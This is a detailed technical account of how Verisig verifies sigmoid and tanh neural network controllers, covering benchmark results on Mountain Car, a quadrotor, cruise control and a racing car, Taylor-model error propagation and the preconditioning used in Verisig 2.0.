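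Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, extended this to hybrid automata, with limits on the number of jumps and the time in each run. The algorithm reports either that the automaton is safe within those limits or that a slightly loosened automaton reaches a slightly enlarged unsafe set. The functions in the automaton must be computable to any requested precision, as the sigmoid is. A network automaton with n hidden layers makes n + 1 jumps and runs for n units of time, so the limits can be set to cover every run. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verifying a sigmoid network is δ-decidable whatever its depth, and take this as strong evidence that their approach is promising.

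The output of the two-neuron network never exceeds 6.494. With a small enough δ, the algorithm must confirm that the output cannot exceed 6.5. But if the limit is set at the output's exact maximum, the algorithm may raise an alarm however small δ is. An engineer would probably want that alarm, since a controller with no safety margin shouldn't be relied on.

Allowing a tolerance also changes how hard the problem is to solve. According to Gao, Avigad and Clarke, solving bounded "there exists" statements with exponentials and sines up to a tolerance is in theory no harder than SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing the range of a network's output up to a tolerance is NP-complete, meaning as hard as SAT, for both sigmoid and ReLU. Without a tolerance, the problem can be harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks*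 (2026) cites a result by Wurm that exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, for activation functions that can imitate the exponential on an interval, such as the arctangent and the bell-shaped Gaussian.

In 2018, dReach already offered the δ guarantee. It translates the reachability question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. In the examples that Ivanov and colleagues tried, dReach did not get beyond a few dozen variables, and a 2 × 64 network needs 130. Tools for linear hybrid systems handled thousands of variables, but the sigmoid's equation is quadratic, and general SMT solvers scaled badly on nonlinear arithmetic. Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow* because it could handle a few hundred variables. Flow* lacks the δ guarantee, so a run may end in "unknown" however small the step and however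 high the order.

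## 2018 to 2020: what was proved with the encoding, and how long it took

Flow* is not guaranteed to return a definite answer, so only trials could show whether its bounds were tight enough for useful proofs. Ivanov and colleagues started in 2018 with two closed-loop systems, a car in a valley and a quadrotor. By 2020 they had added a cruise control system and the racing car. All running times below are for integration-based Verisig, the first version, in which Flow* integrates a differential equation for every neuron.

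### Mountain Car

In reinforcement learning, the field that Mountain Car comes from, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill on its right directly, so it must first back up the left slope to gather speed. With p for position, v for velocity and u for the network's command between −1 and 1, each time step follows

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ,  vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015 uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ).

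Where the hill is steepest, gravity reduces the car's velocity by 0.0025 per step, and the engine can add only 0.0015. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the valley floor at −0.52. Its position cannot fall below −1.2 and its speed cannot exceed 0.07, and each limit adds jumps to the automaton.

Each step reduces the reward by 0.1u², and reaching the goal adds 100. By convention, a controller has solved the task if its reward averages at least 90 over 100 consecutive attempts. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every permitted start. Their controller, a 2 × 16 sigmoid network with a tanh output, took the car's position and velocity as inputs.

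The starting interval was cut into 13 pieces, each between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, and the proof succeeded on 12 of them. For ten of the 12, Flow* showed that the car arrives within 100 steps. That is enough by itself, because each step lowers the reward by at most 0.1, so 100 steps lower it by at most 10. For the other two, the limits were 109 and 112 steps, so the proof also had to show that the car does not use full power all the way.

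The 12 successful pieces took between 465 and 1,424 seconds each, about three hours in total. The pieces near the two ends of the interval took longest. Ivanov and colleagues explain that from those starting positions the car may reach the left limit at −1.2, which makes the automaton branch. They plotted the reachable sets for the piece from −0.5 to −0.48. The uncertainty stayed small until the car came down the left slope at speed, then grew, but not enough to prevent the proof.

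The proof failed for starting positions from −0.6 to −0.59. Ivanov and colleagues then ran the car from −0.6 and got a reward of 88, a real counterexample. The commands had subtracted 12 points from the reward, which takes at least 120 steps even at full power. This run does not show what happens from the other starts in that range. They write that the likely cause is that few training runs began there, and they suggest retraining with more starts from that region. The range is a twentieth of the starting interval, so a two-point shortfall there could easily go unnoticed in an average over 100 random starts.

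### A quadrotor with eight commands

The quadrotor's task is to follow a planned path of straight segments between obstacles. Six numbers describe its state relative to the plan, three for position and three for velocity. The network chooses a pitch angle θ, a roll angle φ and a thrust τ, and with g = 9.81 the velocities obey

v̇ₓ = g tan θ,  v̇ᵧ = −g tan φ,  v̇_z = τ − g.

The network imitates a model predictive controller, which picks each command by optimising over a predicted future. For this problem, the best command always uses extreme values. Each angle is −0.1 or 0.1 radians and the thrust is 7.81 or 11.81, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible commands. The 2 × 20 tanh network has eight outputs, one per command, and acts as a classifier.

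An earlier method could bound how far the quadrotor strays from its plan, but only from one exact starting point. Ivanov and colleagues proved a bound for a square of starting points, up to 5 centimetres off the plan in each horizontal direction. From any of them, the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan along every axis for 30 control steps, which is close enough to avoid the obstacles. They split the square into 16 smaller ones and proved the bound for each. Each proof took between 647 and 3,534 seconds, and together they took seven and a half hours.

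The eight separate commands made this harder than Mountain Car. A continuous output, such as a steering angle, changes gradually with the state, so a single Taylor model can cover the commands for a whole set of states. The quadrotor's command switches abruptly between extremes. If the computed set contains some states where the network tilts the quadrotor left and others where it tilts it right, Flow* has to split the set and follow each part separately, and either part may split again at the next step. With eight commands and 30 steps, there are 8³⁰ conceivable paths, or about 10²⁷.

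The actual number must have been far smaller, since every piece finished within an hour. But it can grow exponentially with the length of the flight, which could make the proof infeasible for longer flights. Ivanov and colleagues suggested skipping any states that Flow* had already verified on another path, which is sound because the future depends only on the current state, but they left this to future work.

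### Adaptive cruise control

The cruise control benchmark has two cars on a straight road. The car in front brakes suddenly, with a command of −2, and the car behind must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration. The gap is initially between 79 and 100 metres, with the front car travelling at 32 to 32.05 metres per second and the rear car at 30 to 30.05.

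A 3 × 20 tanh network with a linear output controls the rear car. Its five inputs are the target speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the front car and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Its designers trained it by supervised learning.

Ivanov and colleagues cut the front car's starting range of 20 metres into 20 pieces. They proved the property on every piece, but each proof took more than nine hours, or over a week in total if run in sequence. The times hardly varied because this plant has no jumps, so the computation never branches.

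### Splitting by hand

All of these starting sets needed splitting because the closed loop amplifies uncertainty. In Mountain Car, for example, the network backs up hard from the leftmost starts and only gently from starts further right, so a single set covering the whole interval has to contain both behaviours.

Splitting does not weaken a proof, because neighbouring pieces share their endpoints, so a property that holds on every piece holds on the whole set. A poor choice of pieces can waste time or leave a piece unresolved, but it cannot produce a false proof. Flow* uses only one processor core, but the pieces are independent, so a machine with many cores can work on them all at once. On 20 cores, the cruise control proof would take as long as its slowest piece.

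Ivanov and colleagues chose the pieces by hand and left an automatic procedure to future work. It is hard to know in advance where to cut. In a later experiment on cruise control, they varied the uncertainty in the front car's position and in the rear car's speed. The true reachable sets hardly changed, but the computed ones grew much more with uncertainty in speed. Cutting the front car's position into equal pieces may therefore not have been the best choice. (They ran this experiment with the 2020 version, which replaces the integration with Taylor series.)

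*ReachNN* (2019), which introduced a rival tool, independently tested integration-based Verisig and mentions no splitting. The goal was to determine whether the system reaches a target region. The test used six small plants with two to four variables, each run once with a sigmoid controller and once with a tanh controller. Verisig proved six of the 12 cases, in 7 to 35 seconds each. In the other six, its sets became too wide to determine whether the system reached the target. Four of these failures involved plants with only two variables and networks of 2 × 20 neurons.

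The other tool, which approximates the whole network by one polynomial and estimates the error by sampling, also proved six cases. On the four cases both tools proved, it took 244 to 1,481 seconds, while Verisig took 7 to 27. Manganaris and colleagues write that early methods of this kind, including Verisig, often had large over-approximation errors.

### Twelve controllers for the racing car

The racing car was the hardest benchmark because its network receives laser distance measurements instead of the car's state. Ivanov and colleagues could not encode the laser model in any other tool available at the time.

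They trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3. DDPG trains one network to steer and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. The car earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 points for a crash. Except in turns, it also lost 0.05 times the square of the steering angle in degrees, which encouraged smooth controllers that would be easier to verify.

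A full laser scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The controllers used 21, 41 or 61 of them. The model determines which wall a ray hits by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners of the turn. The proof therefore branches when the car's position or heading is slightly uncertain and a ray points almost at a corner.

With 21 rays, neighbouring rays are 11.5 degrees apart, so a corner usually falls between two of them. In a full scan, even half a degree of uncertainty leaves it uncertain what some ray hits. Because the possibilities for several uncertain rays combine, Ivanov and colleagues expect the work to grow exponentially with the number of rays. The successful proofs averaged between 1.3 and 3.0 paths per piece.

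For each controller, they first split the 20-centimetre starting strip into 40 pieces, each 0.5 centimetres wide. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres, and gave up after ten hours on the smallest pieces. They trained three controllers with 21 rays for each combination of algorithm and network size, and later drove the physical car with all 12. The table gives the proof results and the number of safe runs out of ten in each of two hallways.

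| Controller | Piece size in the proof | Average time per piece | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 hours | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 1.6 hours | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 3 | no proof | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 4.7 hours | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 hours | 7 | 4 |
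| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 3 | no proof | – | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 hours | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 2.2 hours | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 2.4 hours | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 6.4 hours | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 5.9 hours | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 hours | 9 | 9 |

Verisig verified ten of the 12. The averages don't show how widely the times varied between pieces. When Ivanov and colleagues later timed one of the 2 × 64 controllers again for their journal article, some of its 40 pieces took more than a day.

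With 41 rays, they nearly completed a proof for one 2 × 64 controller trained with TD3. They proved 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting strip, in an average of 3.3 hours each, and stopped the other two after 24 hours, which left 4 millimetres of the strip without a proof. The proofs failed altogether for the 2 × 128 controller with 41 rays and for both controllers with 61 rays.

The network accounted for 5 to 20 per cent of the running time, and the car and its laser model accounted for the rest. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification needed faster methods for the plant as well as the network.

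They took the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a controller reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. In simulation, two DDPG controllers that were hard or impossible to verify at 0.5 centimetres followed very different paths from nearby starts. Network size alone did not determine how hard a controller was to verify. All three of the 2 × 128 networks trained with TD3 passed with the largest pieces, while one of the smaller DDPG networks could not be verified at all.

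### The same controllers on a physical car

The physical hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. A reflected laser ray does not return to the sensor, so the scan shows open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues ran each controller ten times for seven seconds with most of these surfaces covered, and ten more times in the unchanged hallway.

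With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The verified controllers crashed in ten of their 100 runs, although their proofs ruled out any crash in the model. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to laser faults that they could not completely eliminate, and write that the verification result was strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. The results show that the model described the hallway without reflections fairly well, but not that verified controllers were safer than the others, since the two controllers without a proof were safe in 19 of their 20 runs.

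In the unchanged hallway, only 72 of the 120 runs were safe. Among the DDPG controllers with 2 × 64 neurons, no. 1 was proved safe but crashed in all ten runs, while no. 3 had no proof but completed eight of its ten runs safely. The training algorithm predicted safe runs better than the proof did. The six TD3 controllers had 50 safe runs out of 60, and the six DDPG controllers had 22 out of 60.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced much of this in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. They tried it on four of the controllers:

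- DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 1: 24 per cent of the runs were safe
- DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 2: 51 per cent
- TD3, 2 × 64, no. 1: 75 per cent
- TD3, 2 × 128, no. 1: 83 per cent

The two DDPG controllers also did worst of the four on the physical car. Although the faults were easy to imitate, none of the learning algorithms tested produced a controller that could cope with them. Random starting positions and added measurement noise during training did not help enough, because a missing ray changes the input far more than ordinary noise does.

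### What the proofs assume

A proof about the racing car assumes that the car obeys the equations exactly and that the hallway walls return every ray. With the car standing still, Ivanov and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the rays that were not reflected gave distances within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. The proof allows for no error in these distances. The required gap of 0.3 metres to the walls leaves some slack, but the study does not establish how much sensor error it can absorb.

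The model could include such errors by giving each measurement an interval. Ivanov and colleagues point out that standard validation methods could supply error bounds for the car's motion. Reflections are harder to bound, because the reflectivity of the surfaces is unknown and a missing ray can be wrong by several metres. Wider intervals would also make the sets grow faster, and the proof already needs pieces a few millimetres wide.

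The other benchmarks have similar limits. The cruise control proof assumes that the front car brakes with a command of exactly −2, so it does not cover a driver who brakes harder. The quadrotor model assumes that tilt can change instantly, but a real quadrotor needs time to rotate. Mountain Car is an exception because it has no physical counterpart for the model to simplify.

Each of these proofs also covers only a fixed period, which for the racing car is seven seconds, including one turn. In 2021, Ivanov and a new group of co-authors removed this limit for a simulated version of the car. They verified the controller on each of five kinds of track segment and proved that the car leaves every segment in a state from which it can safely enter the next. Together, the proofs cover any track built from these segments, however long.

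Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a modelled car in a single highway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. When they applied this result to a neural controller, they found that the written specification and the simulator supplied with the task contradicted each other. They tried to repair the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

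## 2020: Taylor series replace the integration of each neuron

The network uses only each neuron's value at t = 1, but in integration-based Verisig, Flow* has to integrate from t = 0, with a separate Picard iteration and remainder test for each short step. With integration steps of length 0.1, a 2 × 64 racing controller with a tanh output takes 30 steps per steering command, or 2,100 over a seven-second run.

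Ivanov and colleagues said that integrating each neuron limited the size of problem their tool could handle. They removed this step in their journal article, submitted in February 2020 and published that December. The new version, Taylor-model Verisig, computes a Taylor series with an error bound for each neuron and passes the result directly to the next layer. Ivanov and colleagues reuse this procedure in their 2021 paper on Verisig 2.0, where they credit the journal article for it and add ways to slow the growth of the error.

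### From one layer to the next

The algorithm starts from Taylor models of the network's inputs. Flow* already has these, because the plant and the network belong to the same automaton. In the racing car, for example, the laser distances are polynomials in the car's starting values, each with a remainder. For each layer, the algorithm then takes five steps:

1. Multiply the incoming Taylor models by the layer's weights and add the offsets. This gives a Taylor model for each neuron's weighted sum z.
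2. Bound each z with interval arithmetic. Let c be the midpoint of the resulting interval [a, b] and r half its width.
3. Write out the Taylor series of the sigmoid around c, up to a chosen order k.
4. Bound the error of that series on [a, b].
5. Substitute the Taylor model from step 1 for z in the series. This gives a Taylor model of the neuron's output.

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the command to the plant.

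Steps 3 and 4 use Taylor's theorem, which splits the sigmoid into a polynomial and an error Rₖ:

σ(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + σ″(c)(z − c)²/2 + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)(z − c)ᵏ/k! + Rₖ(z)

Rₖ(z) = σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(z − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!

Here σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of σ and ξ is some unknown point between c and z. Whatever the value of ξ, the error is at most M·rᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, where M is the maximum of |σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾| on [a, b].

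The algorithm uses the interval from step 2 only to set the centre of the Taylor series and the size of the remainder. Step 5 goes back to the polynomial from step 1, so each neuron's output is still a formula in the plant's starting values, which preserves the link between position and steering angle.

The new version approximates the sigmoid with a Taylor series around the middle of the neuron's input range instead of integrating slice by slice, so error can't build up from one slice to the next. For an input between 1.9 and 2.1, a second-order series around 2 is off by less than 0.000007.

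The network is still a hybrid automaton, but its modes no longer have differential equations or a clock that has to reach 1. All the computation happens in the resets, each of which applies one layer's Taylor models. The connection to the plant is unchanged.

The new automaton approximates the network, whereas the 2018 automaton reproduced it exactly. Each reset returns a polynomial plus an interval, which together are guaranteed to contain the neuron's true output, so a proof about the automaton still holds for the network. The error also has an explicit formula, which the first version lacked.

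### Derivatives from a table

The algorithm needs the sigmoid's derivatives at the midpoint c and a bound on one further derivative over the whole interval. Both are easy to get because every derivative of the sigmoid is a polynomial in u = σ(z). The first is u(1 − u), and differentiating a polynomial in u gives another polynomial in u.

The coefficients follow a pattern that Minai and Williams described in 1993 and that Ivanov and colleagues use in their tool. They come from the Eulerian numbers. The Eulerian number A(n, k) counts the ways of ordering the numbers 1 to n so that a number is directly followed by a larger one in exactly k places. For n = 3, the order 3, 2, 1 has no such place, 1, 2, 3 has two, and the other four orders have one each, so the Eulerian numbers are 1, 4 and 1. Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*,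 use the same numbers to forecast growth curves, such as the spread of mobile phones. (The logistic function is the sigmoid under its older name.) With the sum running over k from 0 to n − 1, their formula amounts to

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z) = Σ (−1)ᵏ A(n, k) uᵏ⁺¹(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The third derivative, for instance, is u(1 − u)³ − 4u²(1 − u)² + u³(1 − u). For the seventh, the absolute values of the coefficients are 1, 120, 1191, 2416, 1191, 120 and 1. A program can store this table in advance. For each neuron, it then computes one exponential to get u and finds the derivatives of every order by multiplication and addition.

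A derivative's bounds over an interval are its smallest and largest values there, which occur either at the ends of the interval or where the next derivative is zero. A second-order series needs bounds on the third derivative, so the relevant points are the zeros of the fourth. Rządkowski and colleagues factor the fourth derivative, a polynomial in u, and find zeros at u = ½ and u = ½ ± √6/6, which correspond to z = 0 and z = ±2.29. The third derivative is −1/8 at the first point and 1/24 at the other two. The tool checks which of the three points lie in [a, b], evaluates the third derivative at those and at both ends, and uses the smallest and largest values as the bounds.

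According to Ivanov and colleagues, exact formulas for these turning points are available up to the fourth derivative, which is enough for a third-order series. For higher orders, they compute the bounds numerically and widen them slightly, which keeps the proof valid.

Tanh needs no separate table because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so its n-th derivative at z is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the sigmoid's n-th derivative at 2z. The third derivative of tanh can be as large as 2 in magnitude, sixteen times the sigmoid's maximum of 1/8, so a second-order series for tanh can have an error sixteen times as large on an interval of the same width.

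### A single neuron worked through

The journal article illustrates the steps with a plant that has two state variables, x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.5. The network receives one measurement, whose Taylor model is

y = x₁ + 2x₁² − 0.4x₁x₂ + 3x₂² + [−0.01, 0.01].

The neuron computes σ(0.2y + 0.1). Interval arithmetic bounds each term of y separately and adds the results, which gives [−0.03, 0.884], slightly wider than this Taylor model's true range of [−0.01, 0.86]. The weighted sum z = 0.2y + 0.1 therefore lies in [0.094, 0.2768], with midpoint c = 0.1854 and half-width r = 0.0914.

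At the midpoint the sigmoid is 0.5462, its slope is 0.2479 and its second derivative is −0.0229. The second-order series is therefore

σ(z) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

The remainder depends on the third derivative. Its turning points, 0 and ±2.29, all lie outside the interval, so its extremes are at the ends. The third derivative is −0.1239 at the left end, −0.1208 at the midpoint and −0.1157 at the right end. The factor r³/6 is 0.000127.

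To the right of the midpoint, (z − c)³ is positive and the third derivative is negative, so the error is negative and can reach −0.1208 × 0.000127, or about −0.0000154. To the left, both are negative, so the error is positive and can reach 0.1239 × 0.000127, or about 0.0000158. The remainder for the whole interval is [−0.0000154, 0.0000158], roughly ±1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is tight, since the actual error at the left end is about 1.55 × 10⁻⁵.

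The article gives only the right-hand half of this calculation. It bounds the third derivative between −0.1208 and −0.1157 and puts the error between −0.0000154 and −0.0000147, which is true only at the right end of the interval. The error is zero at the midpoint, so a tool that used the printed range as its remainder could produce a false proof. Ivanov and colleagues note in stating Taylor's theorem that similar bounds hold to the left of the centre, so the slip is probably confined to the example.

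The last step puts the Taylor model of z into the series. Keeping terms up to order 2 gives the neuron's output as

0.5250 + 0.0500x₁ + 0.0995x₁² − 0.0200x₁x₂ + 0.1499x₂²

plus a remainder with three sources. The uncertainty of ±0.01 in the measurement shrinks to ±0.002 when the weight 0.2 multiplies it, and then to about ±0.0005 when the slope 0.2479 does. Dropping the terms of degree three and four adds up to 0.0003 on one side. The sigmoid's own Taylor error adds the 0.000016 computed above.

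So approximating the sigmoid accounts for only a few per cent of the total. Most of the remainder was already in the Taylor model when it reached the neuron, or came from simplifying the polynomial afterwards. A third-order series would cut the sigmoid's contribution to about 0.0000002, but the ±0.0005 from the measurement would remain.

### Why a higher order is not always enough

Ivanov and colleagues write that their algorithm lets the user control the approximation error by choosing a high enough order. In *Verisig 2.0*, they write more generally that Taylor models of high enough order can approximate any differentiable function over a bounded range. This is true only when the neuron's input interval is narrow, as in the example.

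A Taylor series converges inside a circle in the complex plane, which extends from the series' centre to the nearest point where the function breaks down. The sigmoid has no such point on the real line, but its denominator, 1 + e⁻ᶻ, is zero at z = ±iπ, because e^(iπ) and e^(−iπ) both equal −1. A series around 0 therefore converges only for inputs closer to 0 than π, or about 3.14.

The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference from the US standards institute NIST, confirms this limit. Its *Definitions and Generating Functions* gives a series for 2eˣᵗ/(eᵗ + 1) for |t| < π, and at x = 1 that function is twice the sigmoid. Tanh is undefined at ±iπ/2, so its limit is half as large. DLMF's *Maclaurin Series and Laurent Series* gives the condition |z| < π/2 for the tangent, and the same condition applies to tanh because tanh z = −i·tan(iz).

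The effect shows up at low orders already. The table gives the largest error of the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 on two intervals.

| Order | Error on [−2, 2] | Error on [−4, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 1.318 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 2.136 |
| 9 | 0.003 | 3.463 |

Raising the order by two divides the error by about 2.5 on [−2, 2] but multiplies it by about 1.6 on [−4, 4]. On [−4, 4], the constant 0.5 is a better approximation than any polynomial in the table, since its error never exceeds 0.48. For tanh, the error grows in the same way on [−2, 2] and is twice that in the right-hand column.

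When the interval is centred on a point c other than 0, the circle is larger, with radius √(c² + π²), the distance from c to iπ. An interval that lies entirely on one side of 0 always fits inside its circle, so the series converges there. The error bound in step 4 may still grow with the order, because it uses the largest derivative anywhere in the interval. On [0, 8], for example, the largest third and fifth derivatives both occur at 0, and the bound for the series around 4 rises from 1.33 at order 2 to 2.13 at order 4. A tool that relies on this bound gains nothing from the higher order. As a rule, if a neuron's input interval contains 0, raising the order helps only while the interval is narrower than 2π for a sigmoid, or π for a tanh.

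Intervals that wide can occur in practice. For example, a tanh neuron might add up 21 laser distances, each with a weight of 0.5. If each distance is uncertain over a range of 0.3 metres and they all rise together, the weighted sum has a range of 3.15, just past the limit.

As before, splitting the set of starting states reduces the error, because it narrows the input interval of every neuron. With a second-order series, halving a neuron's interval divides the error bound by at least eight. The bound is 1.33 on [−4, 4] and at most 0.0026 on pieces of width 1.

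Other polynomials do not have this limitation. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as desired, but these are generally not the function's Taylor polynomials, which have to match its derivatives at a single point. ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any such function this closely, but Ivanov and colleagues point out that ReachNN may need many samples to bound the error.

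### Shorter proofs

Ivanov and colleagues ran both versions on the four benchmarks from their earlier papers, using the same manual division of the starting sets. The Taylor-model version proved the same properties as its predecessor and was much faster on three of the four.

| Benchmark | Integration-based Verisig, per piece | Taylor-model Verisig, per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, most pieces | over 10 minutes | about half a minute |
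| Cruise control | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Racing car | more than a day for some pieces | under an hour |

For cruise control, this shortened the proof for all 20 pieces from over a week to about eight hours on a single processor core. The two pieces of Mountain Car on which the automaton branches still took much longer than the rest. The gain was smaller on the quadrotor because the motion of the plant takes up more of the computation there, and that part is the same in both versions.

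When Ivanov and colleagues analysed Mountain Car and cruise control networks without the plant, the new version also produced much smaller remainders at the output than the old one. They compared both versions with a mixed-integer program, which matched the new version only on small networks with few inputs.

The racing car's drop from a day to less than an hour is the hardest speedup to explain. In the earlier racing study, the network took only 5 to 20 per cent of the running time, so even removing all of that work would cut 24 hours to about 19 at best. Smaller errors in the steering angle may have kept the set of possible car positions narrower, so that fewer laser rays fell on both sides of a corner and the proof branched less often. The article gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

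*Verisig 2.0* adds to the doubt with new timings of the Taylor-model version on single pieces. Mountain Car took 33 seconds, in line with the 2020 figure. The racing car, with a 2 × 64 tanh network and a starting piece half a centimetre wide, took 52,021 seconds, or about 14 and a half hours. The paper does not comment on the difference. It may have used another controller, and times for this benchmark had always varied widely from piece to piece. The speed-ups on Mountain Car and cruise control are better supported.

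### The comparison with NNV

To compare Taylor models with a different approach, Ivanov and colleagues ran the cruise control benchmark in NNV, a verification tool by Tran and colleagues. NNV represents the possible outputs of a network as star sets. A star set is a centre point plus all combinations of fixed direction vectors whose coefficients satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Star sets can describe the possible outputs of ReLU networks exactly. For smooth activation functions they over-approximate the outputs, though more tightly than some other common shapes. NNV passes the network's output set to a separate program, CORA, which computes the motion of the plant.

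The other three benchmarks were either unsupported by NNV, which accepts only plants without jumps between modes, or of little use for the comparison. Cruise control has no such jumps. It is a demanding test because the range of the two cars' speeds in simulation first narrows and then widens, which makes it difficult for any tool to keep its sets tight.

Either tool can gain accuracy by using shorter time steps, so a fair comparison must consider both speed and accuracy. Ivanov and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings to make the running times similar, with steps of 0.005 seconds in Flow* and 0.001 seconds in CORA. Taylor-model Verisig was still 50 to 100 per cent slower on each of the 20 pieces.

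In return, Verisig's sets were much smaller. When the front car started between 90 and 91 metres along the road, NNV's set of possible speeds at the end of the five seconds was more than three times as large as Verisig's. When it started between 90 and 92 metres, NNV's set was twice as large. None of the other settings tested made NNV's sets significantly tighter, so the extra running time does not seem to explain the difference.

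Ivanov and colleagues think the likely cause is the handover between the two programs. Each time NNV passes a set from the network to the plant or back, it converts the set to another shape, which adds error. Verisig keeps one set of polynomials throughout. The experiment cannot isolate this cause, because the tools also approximate tanh differently and star sets are no longer exact on tanh networks. It also covers only one benchmark, and the developers of one of the two tools ran it.

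By the end of the five seconds, both tools' sets were far larger than the spread of the simulated runs. Doubling the front car's starting range increased the error of both tools further.

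## 2021: Verisig 2.0 limits the growth of the error

In the single-neuron example from 2020, approximating the sigmoid caused only a few per cent of the final remainder. Most of it came from the neuron's input, so a more accurate series would have changed little. Ivanov and colleagues presented Verisig 2.0 in 2021. It keeps the layer-by-layer Taylor series and tries to slow the growth of the remainders that pass from neuron to neuron. It adapts preconditioning and shrink wrapping, two techniques that Berz and Makino had developed for solving differential equations. It can also compute the neurons of a layer in parallel.

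### How one neuron enlarges the remainder

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z has the Taylor model (p, J), and let c be the midpoint of its range. The second-order series for the sigmoid is

σ(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + ½σ″(c)(z − c)² + error, with the error in an interval I_σ.

Substituting p plus J for z and collecting everything outside the polynomial gives the remainder of the neuron's output:

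σ′(c)·J + σ″(c)·Int(p − c)·J + ½σ″(c)·J² + I_σ.

Ivanov and colleagues print this with the square expanded and without the factor ½ on the quadratic terms, probably by mistake, since their series has the factor.

Suppose c = 1, the incoming error J is ±0.01, and r is half the width of the range of p. Since σ′(1) is 0.197 and σ″(1) is −0.091, the term σ′(c)·J contributes ±0.002 for any r, and the term with Int(p − c) contributes ±0.0009r. The J² term is negligible. The series error I_σ is at most about r³/48, because the sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in magnitude.

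For r = 0.2, the bound on the series error is 0.0002, and the inherited error is the largest part of the total. For r = 1 the bound is 0.021, ten times the inherited error, and for r = 2 it is 0.17. The interval bound on p therefore largely determines how fast the remainder grows. If interval arithmetic overestimates the range of p by a factor of two, the bound on the series error rises eightfold. The next layer multiplies the result by its weights, sums the contributions of all the neurons, and applies the same formula to the sum.

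### Preconditioning

Ivanov and colleagues attribute much of this growth to the wrapping effect. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b, where a and b each lie in [−1, 1]. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square of area 8 with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for each sum, which is a box of area 16.

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees removes the excess. The new coordinates are

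w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = √2·a,  w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 = √2·b.

Each varies independently from −√2 to √2, so the set is now an upright square and its box has the correct area of 8.

For a curved set in many dimensions, no rotation fits perfectly. Verisig 2.0 picks one from the linear terms. If every starting variable runs from −1 to 1, a product of several variables is never larger than the variables themselves, so the linear terms usually determine most of the shape. For a whole layer, write the vector of weighted sums as

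z = C + Mx + N + e,

where x is the vector of starting variables, C holds the constants, the matrix M holds the coefficients of the linear terms, N holds the higher-order terms, and e is some error vector in the remainder I. A standard procedure factors M into QR. The columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so Q only rotates or reflects, and R has zeros below its diagonal. In the example, Q is the 45-degree matrix with entries ±1/√2, and R is √2 times the identity.

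Because Q times its transpose Qᵀ is the identity, one can take Q out of every term:

z = Qw, where w = Rx + Qᵀ(C + N) + Qᵀe.

The tool first treats w as a list of new variables with no remainder and computes each neuron's Taylor series for the input Qw. Then it substitutes the formula for w, which gives each neuron's output as a function of the starting variables again. It repeats this in every layer.

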